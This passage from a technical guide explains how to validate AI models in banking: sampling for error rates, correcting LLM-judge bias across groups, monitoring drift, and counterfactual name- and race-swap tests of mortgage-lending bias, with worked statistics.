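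A test that changes only the applicant's name also cannot detect harm through the coverage route, because both versions of the application contain the same documents. If the model misreads a self-employed applicant's accounts, it will probably misread them under either name. The lender in the earlier example could therefore pass a name test and still wrongly refuse self-employed applicants four times as often as salaried ones. To detect this, the validator has to run the model on real documents from both kinds of applicant and compare its figures with the correct ones.

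## Drawing a sample for evaluation

A validator has to choose which of a model's outputs people will check, and how many. Suppose a model has summarised the transcripts of all 20,000 customer calls in a bank's collection. Speakers of a minority dialect made 800 of the calls, or 4%. The model gets 10% of its summaries wrong, both for dialect speakers and for other callers, but nobody at the bank knows this. The reviewers have time to check 300 summaries.

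### A simple random sample

In a simple random sample, every call has the same chance of selection. If the reviewers find that a share $\hat p$ of $n$ summaries are wrong, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true error rate is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

If a validator repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of these intervals should contain the true rate. For 300 calls and an error rate of 10%, the margin is ±3.4 percentage points. But only about 12 of the 300 calls will come from dialect speakers, and for them the margin is ±17 points. Reviewers would have to check about 3,750 calls to get 150 from dialect speakers this way.

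Even the ±17 is unreliable. It implies an error rate between −7% and 27%, and an error rate can't be negative. The formula assumes that $\hat p$ would follow a bell curve over repeated samples, which is approximately true for large samples but not for 12 calls. There is a 28% chance that the reviewers will find no errors in those 12. The formula then gives an error rate of 0% with a margin of zero, as if it were certain that the model never makes mistakes about dialect speakers. Over repeated samples, the interval would contain the true 10% only about 71% of the time.

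Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found that the problem persists in larger samples. In their simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 cases. For small samples they recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. If $k$ of the $n$ summaries are wrong, the 95% Wilson interval, with $z = 1.96$, runs between the two values of

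$$\frac{k + z^2/2 \;\pm\; z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}$$

If the reviewers find no errors in 12 calls, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 24%. If they find one, it runs from 1.5% to 35%. These intervals reflect the uncertainty better, but they are too wide to be of much use to the bank, so it needs more calls from dialect speakers.

### Sampling each group separately

A stratified sample gets them by drawing from each group in chosen numbers. To estimate the error rate for all calls, the validator then weights each group's error rate $\hat p_h$ by the group's share of all calls, $W_h$:

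$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h \qquad\qquad \text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)}{n_h}}$$

The weights matter when error rates differ between groups. If the model got 20% of summaries wrong for dialect speakers and 9.6% for other callers, the true overall error rate would still be 10%. A validator who checked 150 calls from each group and took a simple average would report 14.8%.

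The table compares three ways of allocating the same 300 reviews. Its last column gives the detection floor, the smallest disparity that a test could reliably find. "Reliably" here means with an 80% chance at the usual 5% significance level, assuming an error rate of 10% for other callers and a higher rate for dialect speakers.

| Calls checked | Margin for dialect speakers | Margin for all calls | Detection floor |
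|---|---|---|---|
| 300 at random (about 12 from dialect speakers) | ±17 points | ±3.4 points | 30 to 40 points, depending on the test |
| 50 from dialect speakers, 250 from others | ±8.3 points | ±3.6 points | about 19 points |
| 150 from each group | ±4.8 points | ±4.6 points | about 12 points |

Checking 50 calls from dialect speakers halves the margin of error for that group and reduces overall precision by almost nothing. Checking 150 calls from each group is better if the main purpose is to compare them. Even then, the test would probably not detect the difference if a model made mistakes for 15% of dialect speakers and 10% of everyone else.

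A validator should therefore report the smallest disparity the test could detect with the result. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a thesis, calculates this minimum for each group size and uses Bayesian methods for small groups. *KAISEN* (2026), an auditing framework for clinical risk models, flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them, and warns that an estimate from too few cases is not evidence that a disparity is absent.

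The margins also depend on which calls the validator wants to draw conclusions about. If those were only the 800 dialect calls already in the archive, checking 150 would leave 650 unknown, and the margin would shrink from ±4.8 to ±4.3 points. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A bank deciding whether to approve a model cares about future calls, so it should use the wider margin.

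All these formulas assume that the calls are independent. If the 150 dialect calls came from 50 customers who each called three times about the same problem, errors on the same customer's calls would tend to occur together. With a correlation of 0.3 between those errors, the 150 calls would give about as much information as 94 independent calls, and the margin would grow to ±6.1 points. The simplest remedy is to sample customers and take one call from each, weighting the results if frequent callers should count for more.

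### Why more data does not cure selection

A bank may be tempted to skip careful sampling and check as many calls as it can. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for what goes wrong. Suppose the bank keeps the half of its transcripts with the highest speech-recognition confidence scores and checks all 10,000 of them. Let $G$ be 1 for a call with a wrong summary and 0 for any other call. Let $R$ be 1 for a call in the sample and 0 for a call outside it. Then

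$$\underbrace{\bar G_{\text{sample}} - \bar G_{\text{all}}}_{\text{error}} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $f$ is the share of calls in the sample, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $G$ over all calls, and $\rho$ is the correlation over all calls between being in the sample and having a wrong summary.

The formula follows from the definition of the sample's error rate, which is the average of $R \times G$ over all calls divided by $f$, the average of $R$. Subtracting the true error rate leaves the covariance of $R$ and $G$, divided by $f$. A covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Dividing that by $f$ gives the square root in the formula. The proof doesn't require a random sample, but it does require the recorded outcomes to be right.

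Suppose that clear recordings get slightly better summaries, so that $\rho$ is −0.05. With half the calls included, the square root equals 1, and $\sigma$ is 0.3 for an error rate of 10%. The error in the bank's estimate is therefore −0.05 × 1 × 0.3 = −0.015, so the bank finds an error rate of 8.5% instead of 10%. This selection would be easy to overlook, because the sample includes about 51% of the calls with correct summaries and 42.5% of those with wrong ones. But the usual interval for 10,000 calls runs from 8.0% to 9.0%, so the bank would confidently rule out the true rate.

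A simple random sample of 400 calls has a standard error of 0.015, the same size as the error from selection. In this sense the 10,000 transcripts inform the bank about as well as 400 random ones. The general approximation is

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

The formula uses the share of calls included, not the number. If the bank had 2 million calls and selected 1 million of them in the same way, the sample would still be equivalent to about 400 random calls.

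Much weaker selection can cause as much error when the sample covers a small part of the population. Meng used a large survey from before the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would also be only about as accurate as 400 random answers. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found the same pattern in surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India. A survey with a median of 25,000 respondents overestimated uptake by 37% on average, while a designed survey of about 2,700 overestimated it by 14%.

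The bank cannot calculate $\rho$ from its 10,000 calls, because it has not checked the excluded ones. It could give extra weight to the kinds of call that the sample under-represents. Meng shows that weighting often reduces the error but rarely removes it, because the bank has to estimate the weights, and uneven weights add further error.

*Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) proposes combining a large, selected dataset with a proper survey sample. A bank is better placed to do this than a pollster because it holds the missing cases. If it checked 300 random calls from the excluded half, it would find an error rate of about 11.5%. Averaging the rates for the two halves would give an overall estimate of 10%, with a margin of about ±1.8 points.

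### Finding groups without labels

So far the validator has known which callers speak the dialect, but a bank's files are unlikely to record this. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' suggestion of clustering texts by embedding has a fuller description in Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*. Applied to the calls, it has four steps:

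1. Compute an embedding for each transcript.
2. Reduce each embedding, which may have hundreds of numbers, to a few that preserve most of the differences between texts.
3. Run a clustering algorithm, which puts transcripts with similar numbers in the same cluster.
4. Draw a sample from each cluster, in proportion to its size or with extra cases from clusters that matter more.

The original method is for systems that answer questions from a set of documents. It samples documents from each cluster and has a language model write test questions about them. This covers the documents well but may not cover the questions employees ask, so a bank with a log of real questions should sample those too.

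Clustering helps only with groups that the embedding separates, and most embeddings mainly reflect a text's topic. Suppose the algorithm finds 20 clusters, such as card disputes and mortgage arrears, and dialect speakers make 4% of the calls in each. Drawing 15 calls from every cluster gives 300 calls, of which about 12 are from dialect speakers, the same number expected in a simple random sample of that size. The bank would learn almost nothing about dialect speakers from so few calls, even though the sample would look balanced.

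Shortening the embeddings makes this more likely. Principal component analysis, a common technique for doing so, keeps the directions in which the texts vary most. A difference between 4% of the texts and the rest contributes only about 15% as much variance as an equally large difference between two halves, so the technique may discard it. Some clustering algorithms, such as DBSCAN, also label texts in sparse regions as noise. A validator should sample that noise as its own cluster, because it may include unusual callers.

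Partial separation can also mislead reviewers. Suppose one cluster of 1,000 calls contains 400 of the 800 dialect calls, and the other 400 are scattered among the remaining 19,000. If the reviewers check 150 calls from that cluster and 150 from the rest, they will see about 63 dialect calls instead of 12. But 60 of those represent only half of the group, perhaps the speakers with the most distinctive speech, and about three represent the other half. With the correct weights, the margin for all dialect speakers is still ±17 points. The reviewers can use the 60 calls to draw a conclusion only about the dialect calls in that cluster, with a margin of ±7.6 points.

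Bhattacharyya and colleagues say that the embedding must capture the kind of segment the validator wants to find. The validator can check this by taking 50 calls from known dialect speakers and seeing which clusters they fall into. If they are spread over the clusters in the same proportions as other calls, the clustering doesn't help find the group. The validator should also read some transcripts from each cluster to see what they have in common, and repeat the clustering with different settings to see whether the same groups appear.

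If the embedding fails this check, reviewers can search for the group directly. They could listen to 30-second extracts from 3,750 random calls, which would take about 31 hours, and then fully check the 150 or so calls in which they hear the dialect. This takes more work than clustering, but it gives a random sample of dialect calls, though it will miss any dialect speakers they fail to recognise.

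### Human reviewers

Meng's formula assumes that the recorded outcomes are right, so the reviewers need a clear definition of a wrong summary. One reviewer may count a missing date as an error while another counts only false statements. Having two people check the same summaries independently shows how consistently they apply the definition, but the percentage on which they agree can look better than it is. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

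$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In the formula for kappa, $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose that two reviewers each mark 30 of 300 summaries as wrong and agree on 270 of the 300, or 90%. If each had marked 30 at random, they would still agree on about 82%, because both would leave most summaries unmarked. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44. The reviewers marked only 15 of the same summaries as wrong, and each marked 15 that the other did not. An error rate from reviewers like these depends heavily on who did the reviewing.

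Validators should calculate agreement separately for each group, since reviewers may find some callers harder to understand. High agreement does not prove that the labels are right, because two reviewers who don't know a dialect may misread it in the same way. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), a study of African American English, recruited native speakers to judge sentences and found substantial agreement among them. A bank can also recruit native speakers to review at least part of its sample, and should have them listen to the recordings instead of relying on error-prone transcripts.

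### Automated judges

Reviewers can check 300 summaries by hand but not all 20,000, so many developers use a second language model to judge whether each summary is wrong, given the call. Sudjianto and colleagues are wary of this, because the judge may have the same flaws as the model it assesses and its verdicts are hard to explain. They prefer to compare the embeddings of sentences in the output with those of sentences in the source. This is more transparent but can miss errors, because "has missed a payment" and "has not missed a payment" may have very similar embeddings. They also propose classifiers that detect contradictions, which should catch some of these errors.

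Sudjianto and colleagues calibrate any machine score against human labels in two stages. The validator first fits a curve that turns each score into the probability that a person would accept the output. The validator then uses a separate set of human labels to find a cutoff $\hat q$ such that, in 90% of cases, the human verdict had a calibrated probability of at least $1 - \hat q$. For a new summary, the validator keeps every verdict with a probability of at least $1 - \hat q$ as a possibility.

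Suppose $\hat q$ is 0.7, so a verdict counts as possible only if its probability is at least 0.3. A summary with an 85% chance of being acceptable has one possible verdict, because "wrong" has a probability of 0.15. A summary with a 60% chance has two possible verdicts, so a person should review it.

The 90% is an average over all calls, and it can hide poor results for a small group. If the possible verdicts included the human one for only 66% of summaries of dialect speakers' calls but 91% of summaries of other calls, the average could still be 90%. Sudjianto and colleagues acknowledge that the size and diversity of the human sample may limit the method. To detect such a gap, the validator needs enough labelled calls from each group to measure its percentage separately.

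### Correcting a judge's error rate

Even a fairly good judge can report a badly wrong error rate. Suppose it flags 80% of wrong summaries (its sensitivity, $s$) and passes 90% of good ones (its specificity, $c$). If the true error rate is $\theta$, the share it flags is

$$q = \theta s + (1-\theta)(1-c)$$

With a true rate of 10%, the judge flags 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17% of summaries. More than half of those are false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving the equation for the true rate:

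$$\hat\theta = \frac{q + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

This gives (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70 = 10%. The validator has to estimate $s$ and $c$ from summaries that people have also labelled, and the uncertainty in these estimates makes the result less certain. If people label 300 random calls and the judge scores all 20,000, the margin from Lee and colleagues' variance formula is about ±5.1 points, wider than the ±3.4 from the 300 human labels alone. The judge is worth using this way only if it is much more accurate. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%, the margin would fall to about ±1.9.

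A method called PPI++ makes better use of a mediocre judge. It starts from the human error rate and adjusts it for any sign that the labelled calls were unusually easy or hard:

$$\hat\theta = \hat p_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,(q_{\text{all}} - q_{\text{labelled}})$$

For example, suppose the reviewers find errors in 9% of the 300 calls. The judge flags 15% of those calls but 17% of all 20,000, which suggests that the 300 were slightly easier than average. The best value of $\lambda$ for this judge is about 0.45, so the corrected rate is 9% + 0.45 × 2% = 9.9%. The margin of error is about ±2.8 points, which is narrower than it would be with the human labels alone.

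Lee and colleagues point out that methods like PPI++ can give biased results if the labelled cases come from a different population than the rest. Their own correction can remain valid in that situation, but only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both populations. When the bank can label a random sample of its own calls, PPI++ is the better choice.

### When the judge's errors differ by group

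Suppose call summaries are equally accurate for dialect speakers and other callers. The judge misclassifies some dialect expressions as errors, so it wrongly flags 20% of the good summaries for dialect speakers and 10% of those for other callers.

| | Dialect speakers | Other callers |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong summaries that the judge flags | 80% | 80% |
| Good summaries that the judge flags | 20% | 10% |
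| All summaries that the judge flags | 26% | 17% |
| Error rate after a correction based on other callers | 22.9% | 10% |
| Error rate after a separate correction for each group | 10% | 10% |

The judge creates a false disparity of nine points, and a single correction for everyone enlarges it to almost 13. With different error rates, the judge could also hide a real disparity. If the model got 20% of dialect speakers' summaries wrong, and the judge flagged only half of those and 9% of the correct ones, the judge would flag about 17% of summaries in both groups.

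*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains why the single correction makes things worse. The correction divides by $J = s + c - 1$, which is 0.7 for other callers, and this magnifies any mismatch between the groups. Fiedler compared two models rather than two groups of people, but the algebra is the same. On a set of biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. A shared correction there indicated with high confidence that the less accurate model was the more accurate one.

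Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each side of a comparison, along with the difference and its uncertainty. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the validator should not use the same correction for both sides. A shared correction may still be wrong when the interval includes zero, because a small labelled sample could easily miss a real difference.

Limited evidence suggests that AI judges treat groups of people differently. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers and GPT-5.2 scored the same educational answers in ten African languages. The speakers usually gave higher scores, and the gap was larger for some languages, such as Yoruba and Zulu, so ranking the languages by GPT-5.2's scores alone would have been misleading.

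*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a model's labels with those of individual people in three datasets. In one dataset, the model disagreed with 38% of Black evaluators' labels and 23% to 30% of labels from other ethnic groups. None of the study's 21 tests was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study also measured which groups' opinions the model matched, not which groups' speech it misjudges. A bank therefore can't assume that its judge is either fair or unfair.

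Better judges reduce the problem but don't remove it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested whether eight judges changed their preference when two answers swapped places. The weakest did so 32% of the time, and the strongest family between 12% and 15%. Taking a majority vote of several judges may help less than expected. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 90% of the time, but if they always make the same mistakes, it will be right only 80% of the time. In the study, predictions that assumed independence were typically off by eight or nine percentage points.

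*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) calibrates a judge so that its errors are more even across groups. The researchers tested it on 1,000 groups formed from embeddings. On four of five datasets, it lowered calibration error by 10% to 60% compared with the best alternative, and on the fifth it made almost no difference. This is promising, but a test on such groups can miss a dialect for the same reason that clustering can.

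For a small group, human labels alone are often best. In the example, 150 human labels for dialect speakers give a margin of ±4.8 points. PPI++ would narrow this to ±4.4 at best, and Lee and colleagues' correction would widen it to about ±12. The judge is more useful for finding suspicious summaries for people to read.

### Checking the sample against live use

A sample can only represent the calls of the period it came from. Sudjianto and Zhang include data drift and concept drift in monitoring. Data drift is a change in the mix of inputs, such as more calls from dialect speakers. Concept drift is a change in how the inputs relate to the right output. For example, if a bank introduces a payment holiday and wants summaries to mention who qualifies, a summary that would once have been complete may now be incomplete.

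For data drift, many lenders compare the old share $e_h$ of each type of case with the new share $a_h$, using the population stability index:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_h (a_h - e_h)\,\ln\frac{a_h}{e_h}$$

A common rule of thumb is to take no action when the index is below 0.1. Suppose the bank buys a rival's branches and dialect speakers' share of calls doubles from 4% to 8%. The index would be only 0.03, so the change would not raise an alarm. If the model's error rate were 20% for dialect speakers and 9.6% for others, the overall rate would rise only from 10% to 10.4%. But at the same call volume, twice as many dialect speakers would get wrong summaries. A separate alarm for each group is therefore safer.

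If only the mix of calls has changed, the validator can update the weights in the stratified estimate without checking any more calls. The same approach works for clusters, as long as the validator also looks for new calls that don't fit any existing cluster. Concept drift requires fresh labels. Checking 50 new calls from each group every month gives a margin of ±8.3 points per group for a single month and ±4.8 points for three months combined.

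A bank also needs to retest when its supplier changes the model. Payzun and colleagues would treat a new version of any component, including the retrieval system or the prompt, as a controlled change that requires tests on known failures and high-risk cases. They would also keep the same version of the judge, since the effect of a new judge could be mistaken for a change in the model.

Running the old and new models on the same calls gives a more precise comparison than drawing a new sample. Suppose that on 150 dialect calls both models get 12 summaries wrong, the old model alone gets another three wrong, and the new model alone gets another nine wrong. The error rate rises from 10% to 14%. Because only 12 calls had different results, the margin of error on this four-point rise is ±4.5 points, compared with ±7.3 for two separate samples of 150. The margin is still larger than the rise, so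 the bank cannot yet rule out chance.

Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, studied paired comparisons that test whether an update changed the gap between groups. In one setting with 1,250 cases per reporting period, intervals from one standard method contained the true change 92% of the time, and those from another 85%. They want anyone who reports that an update reduced a disparity to justify the method, state how large a reduction must be to count, and give each group's results separately. Separate results matter because a gap also shrinks when the model gets worse for the group it used to serve better.

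## Tests that change only the applicant's identity

A validator can test whether a model responds to an applicant's identity by giving it two versions of a file that differ only in that identity. The two versions are called a counterfactual pair. If the model approves one and denies the other, the applicant's finances cannot explain the difference, because they are the same in both.

The method comes from labour economics. In a field experiment published in 2004, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers invented résumés under racially suggestive names. Employers called back applicants with white-sounding names more often. Abdullah X explains that the design became influential because it holds qualifications constant. It is easier to apply to language models. An employer would notice two copies of one résumé under different names, but a model that keeps no memory between requests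 can be given both versions of every file.

### Counting the decisions that change

Suppose a lender runs 1,000 pairs through a model, each with a minority version and a white version of one application.

| | White version denied | White version approved |
|---|---|---|
| Minority version denied | 270 | 60 |
| Minority version approved | 30 | 640 |

The model denied 33% of the minority versions and 30% of the white versions, a gap of three percentage points. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the validator can use McNemar's test, which needs only the pairs with different decisions. If the model denied only the minority version in $b$ pairs and only the white version in $c$ pairs, the statistic is

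$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-30)^2}{90} = 10$$

If the model favoured neither group, each of the 90 changed decisions would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 30 would then occur about twice in 1,000 tests (p ≈ 0.002). The 95% margin of error on the three-point gap is ±1.9 points.

Pairing makes the test much more precise. If the lender had compared 1,000 minority applicants with 1,000 different white applicants and found the same two denial rates as in the paired test, the margin of error would have been ±4.1 percentage points, and the gap could have been due to chance. With 90 changed decisions in 1,000 pairs, the smallest gap the paired test can reliably detect is about 2.7 points.

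When only a few decisions change, the validator should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. In the mortgage experiment by Tripathy and Buckmann, the 22 changed decisions split 12 to 10. Fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 83% of the time.

Many audits report the flip rate, the share of pairs with different decisions. In the example it is 9%, but it would also be 9% if the changes had split 45 to 45, leaving no gap. A high flip rate without a gap is still a defect, because loans depend on chance or an irrelevant detail, but it is not evidence that the model disfavours a group.

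For interest rates and risk scores, the validator can average the within-pair differences across all pairs. This often reveals more than comparing approvals, because a model can recommend higher rates for one group without recommending that anyone be denied.

### What a race label, a name or a city can show

The way a validator signals the applicant's identity strongly affects the result. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) compared three signals on the same loans. They created 6,000 experimental applications by giving each of 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 every combination of three credit scores (640, 715 and 790) and two races (Black and white). The prompt also gave the income, loan amount, property value, state, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had to recommend approval or denial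 and choose an interest rate between 3% and 10%.

Two further experiments replaced the race label with a name or a city. The names were ones that more than 80% of survey respondents had perceived as Black or as white, and the cities were those with the largest and smallest shares of Black residents in each state.

| Signal | Approval rate for the Black version | Interest rate for the Black version | What the result leaves open |
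|---|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 8.5 points lower | 35 basis points higher | Whether the model would infer race from an ordinary file |
| Name | 1.3 points lower | 10 basis points higher | Whether the model responds to race, class or how common the name is |
| City | 0.3 points lower, which could be chance | 6 basis points higher | Whether the model responds to race or to the local economy |

The approval figure for cities comes from slides on the same study by Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026).

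*Stated race* gives the clearest signal. The 8.5-point gap matched the effect of cutting a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points. But lenders are not allowed to use race in these decisions and rarely have reason to put it in a prompt. A race label can also make a model refuse to answer. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for only 74% of the applications labelled as Black, but for nearly all of those labelled as white. Validators should count refusals as an outcome, because an audit that drops them would miss this difference.

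*Names* appear in almost every loan file, so a name test is closer to normal use. However, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentFairBench* that names associated with a race also suggest social class and differ in familiarity, and that no name test can fully separate these factors. A gap in results shows that the model treats some names worse than others, which a lender should fix even though the test does not show that race is the reason.

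*Neighbourhoods* are the hardest signal to interpret. An address can affect a property's resale value, so a model that responds to it may be using relevant information, a proxy for race, or both. An address can also be a very weak signal of race. Bowen and colleagues compared a city that is 92% Black with one that is 10% Black in Georgia, but their two cities in Montana were 1.2% and 0.6% Black. So the small effect of cities in their study is not good evidence that the model ignores neighbourhoods.

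Different signals for the same group can even lead to opposite conclusions about bias. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled race with names, dialect, earlier conversations or a direct statement. GPT-5.2's legal answers appeared to favour Black users with some signals and disfavour them with others. Across the study, the choice of signal affected the answers more than the choice of race did. A validator should therefore test every signal that the system will receive in use and report each result separately.

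### Who faces the largest gaps

Bowen and colleagues found larger gaps for riskier loans. For applicants with a credit score of about 654, the approval gap for stated race grew to 13.3 percentage points and the interest-rate gap to 47 basis points. On an average loan of $334,000, the higher rate would cost a Black borrower about $35,700 more over 30 years. Hispanic applicants also fared worse than white applicants, but better than Black applicants. In a separate experiment, the model approved 70-year-olds 1.6 points less often than 30-year-olds. There was no significant difference between men and women.

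The researchers repeated the main experiment on eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and all eight recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. Meta's Llama 3 8B approved every application, so an audit of approvals alone would have found no racial disparity. Larger models were not reliably less biased. Claude 3 Opus had an approval gap of 9.8 points, much larger than that of the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet.

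*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found that racial gaps in real US mortgage denial rates shrink to one or two percentage points after allowing for applicants' recorded risk. Unrecorded risk factors explain at least part of the remaining gap. GPT-4 Turbo's gap for names was about the same size as this remaining gap, and its gap for stated race was several times larger.

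### Building and running the pairs

A validator could run the test in eight steps:

1. Choose the decision, the main comparison and the number of pairs before seeing any results.
2. Draw files at random from the applications that the system will handle, whether or not the lender approved them. Add extra files close to the approval line, where decisions change most easily, and weight the results to allow for this.
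3. List every place where each file reveals the applicant's identity.
4. Write both versions, using at least a dozen names for each group so that one unusual name cannot produce the result.
5. Compare the two versions with a program that highlights every difference, and have a person read a sample.
6. Send each version in a separate request, with the model version, prompt and settings that the lender uses.
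7. Send some files twice without changes, and make harmless edits to others.
8. Report the number of changed decisions in each direction, the gap, its margin and the detection floor. Do the same for prices, refusals and stated reasons.

Step 7 shows how often trivial edits change a decision. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) made 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, and found that about 5% of decisions changed. Such noise changes decisions in both directions about equally, so it raises the flip rate without creating a gap between groups.

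When a test covers several groups, the spread between their highest and lowest scores should be compared with the spread across the same number of repeated runs of one file. Morla and colleagues compared the spread of six groups with the difference between only two runs. Six random scores spread about 2.25 times as widely as two even without any disparity, and the researchers at first mistook this extra spread for bias.

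A model that drafts credit memos may not make a decision that the validator can compare. Reviewers who don't know which version they are reading can instead record whether each memo recommends approval or mentions a particular strength, such as steady cash flow. McNemar's test works on any such yes-or-no answer.

### Files with identity throughout the text

In a short structured application, the validator only has to change one field. But in a real file, the name may also appear in letters, email addresses, bank statements and call transcripts, and an employer's reference may call the applicant "he". If the validator changes only the form, the file contradicts itself, which makes the new identity less clear and may itself look suspicious.

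In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) ran this kind of test on real call transcripts. Models had to judge from the transcripts how well call-centre staff had performed. The researchers' software changed the employee's name and pronouns throughout. In some tests it also added phrases, such as a religious expression or a few words of Spanish. A language model then checked whether the meaning was unchanged. The software retried failed versions up to three times and discarded those that still failed.

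Discarding files that fail the rewrite can introduce selection bias, because files full of personal detail are the hardest to rewrite and perhaps the most likely to produce unequal decisions. A validator should report the number and kinds of files that failed, and rewrite some of them by hand.

The flip rates for the 18 models in that study ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%. These rates count changes in both directions and average over 13 attributes, including politeness and past performance scores, so they are not estimates of discrimination. The study was also about employees, not customers.

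A résumé can reveal an applicant's sex or ethnic background even without a name or pronouns. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) had to neutralise job titles to anonymise German résumés, because many German titles reveal sex. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave nine models invented résumés whose only clues to ethnic background were in a section on community activities and interests. The models identified the intended background 76% of the time on average. They always succeeded when the clues were obvious, but with faint clues the rate ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model.

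A file can therefore contradict a new name even after the validator has replaced every mention of the old one. The validator can replace the contradictory passages with neutral text in both versions and test the name alone. The validator can also write details to match each group, which gives a stronger signal but adds new differences. For example, if one version mentions running a charity and the other mentions watching football, the model may be responding to the evidence of responsibility. Running both tests helps to tell these explanations apart.

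A model can also recognise an applicant's background without it having much effect on the score. When Chen and Xiao's models scored the résumés for suitability, the differences between ethnic groups were below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale.

### More financial detail and newer models

Test prompts usually contain much less information than a loan file, which can distort the results. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, asked five open models from 2024 to set interest rates for 197 simulated mortgage applicants. One prompt gave only the applicant's race and credit score. Another added income, loan amount and the two ratios that mortgage lenders commonly use.

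| Model | Extra interest for Black applicants, short prompt | Extra interest for Black applicants, fuller prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 basis points | 5 basis points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 14 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 |

With the fuller prompt, all five models recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. The short prompt had given the opposite result for Command R, so a validator who used only that prompt would have got the direction of the gap wrong. A model can also favor a group on one outcome and disadvantage it on another. On the short prompt, Mistral's confidence in approving applicants with credit scores below 600 was higher for Black applicants than for white ones, but it recommended higher interest rates for the Black applicants.

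Cook and Kazinnik also replaced the race label with a university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young. Almost all of Brigham Young's students belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, so this comparison mixes race with religion. With the fuller prompt, the five gaps ranged from one to 16 basis points, and three were larger than the 6.5 basis points that an earlier study had found among human lenders after controlling for similar financial details.

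Most of the large gaps come from models that were current in 2023 or 2024. In February 2026, Basu and Chakraborty tested 11 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on short invented cases in ten fields. In lending, changing names or other signs of identity altered none of about 110 decisions. That is encouraging, but the 95% interval for the flip rate runs up to 3.4%, so the test could not rule out a gap like the three-point one in the worked example. Each model judged only about ten lending cases, and the evidence is weaker if all the models received the same ones.

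Invented cases may also be too simple. When Basu and Chakraborty built criminal-justice cases from real court records, GPT-5.2 changed 7.5% of its decisions after identity swaps, compared with 3.7% across all 11 models on invented cases. The comparison is imperfect because the models differed, but it is a reason to test with real loan files.

Other recent work also found little sign of a lending gap. Morla and colleagues tested four models and found consistent differences between groups only in hiring, where white male names received the lowest scores. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) changed only the names in requests to five models and found no significant gaps.

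### Neighbourhoods and reasons for denial

A November 2026 audit by Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, *Hidden in the Reasons*, found much larger gaps. The researchers started with real home loan applications that US lenders had denied in 2023, all from census tracts (small statistical areas) with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They matched each tract with a mostly white tract in the same metropolitan area that had a similar income level.

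Each model judged every application twice, once with the original tract's income level and minority share and once with the white tract's. The applicant's own finances stayed the same. The 8,373 pairs came from California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas. Four open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, judged them under four prompts, which gave 267,936 decisions.

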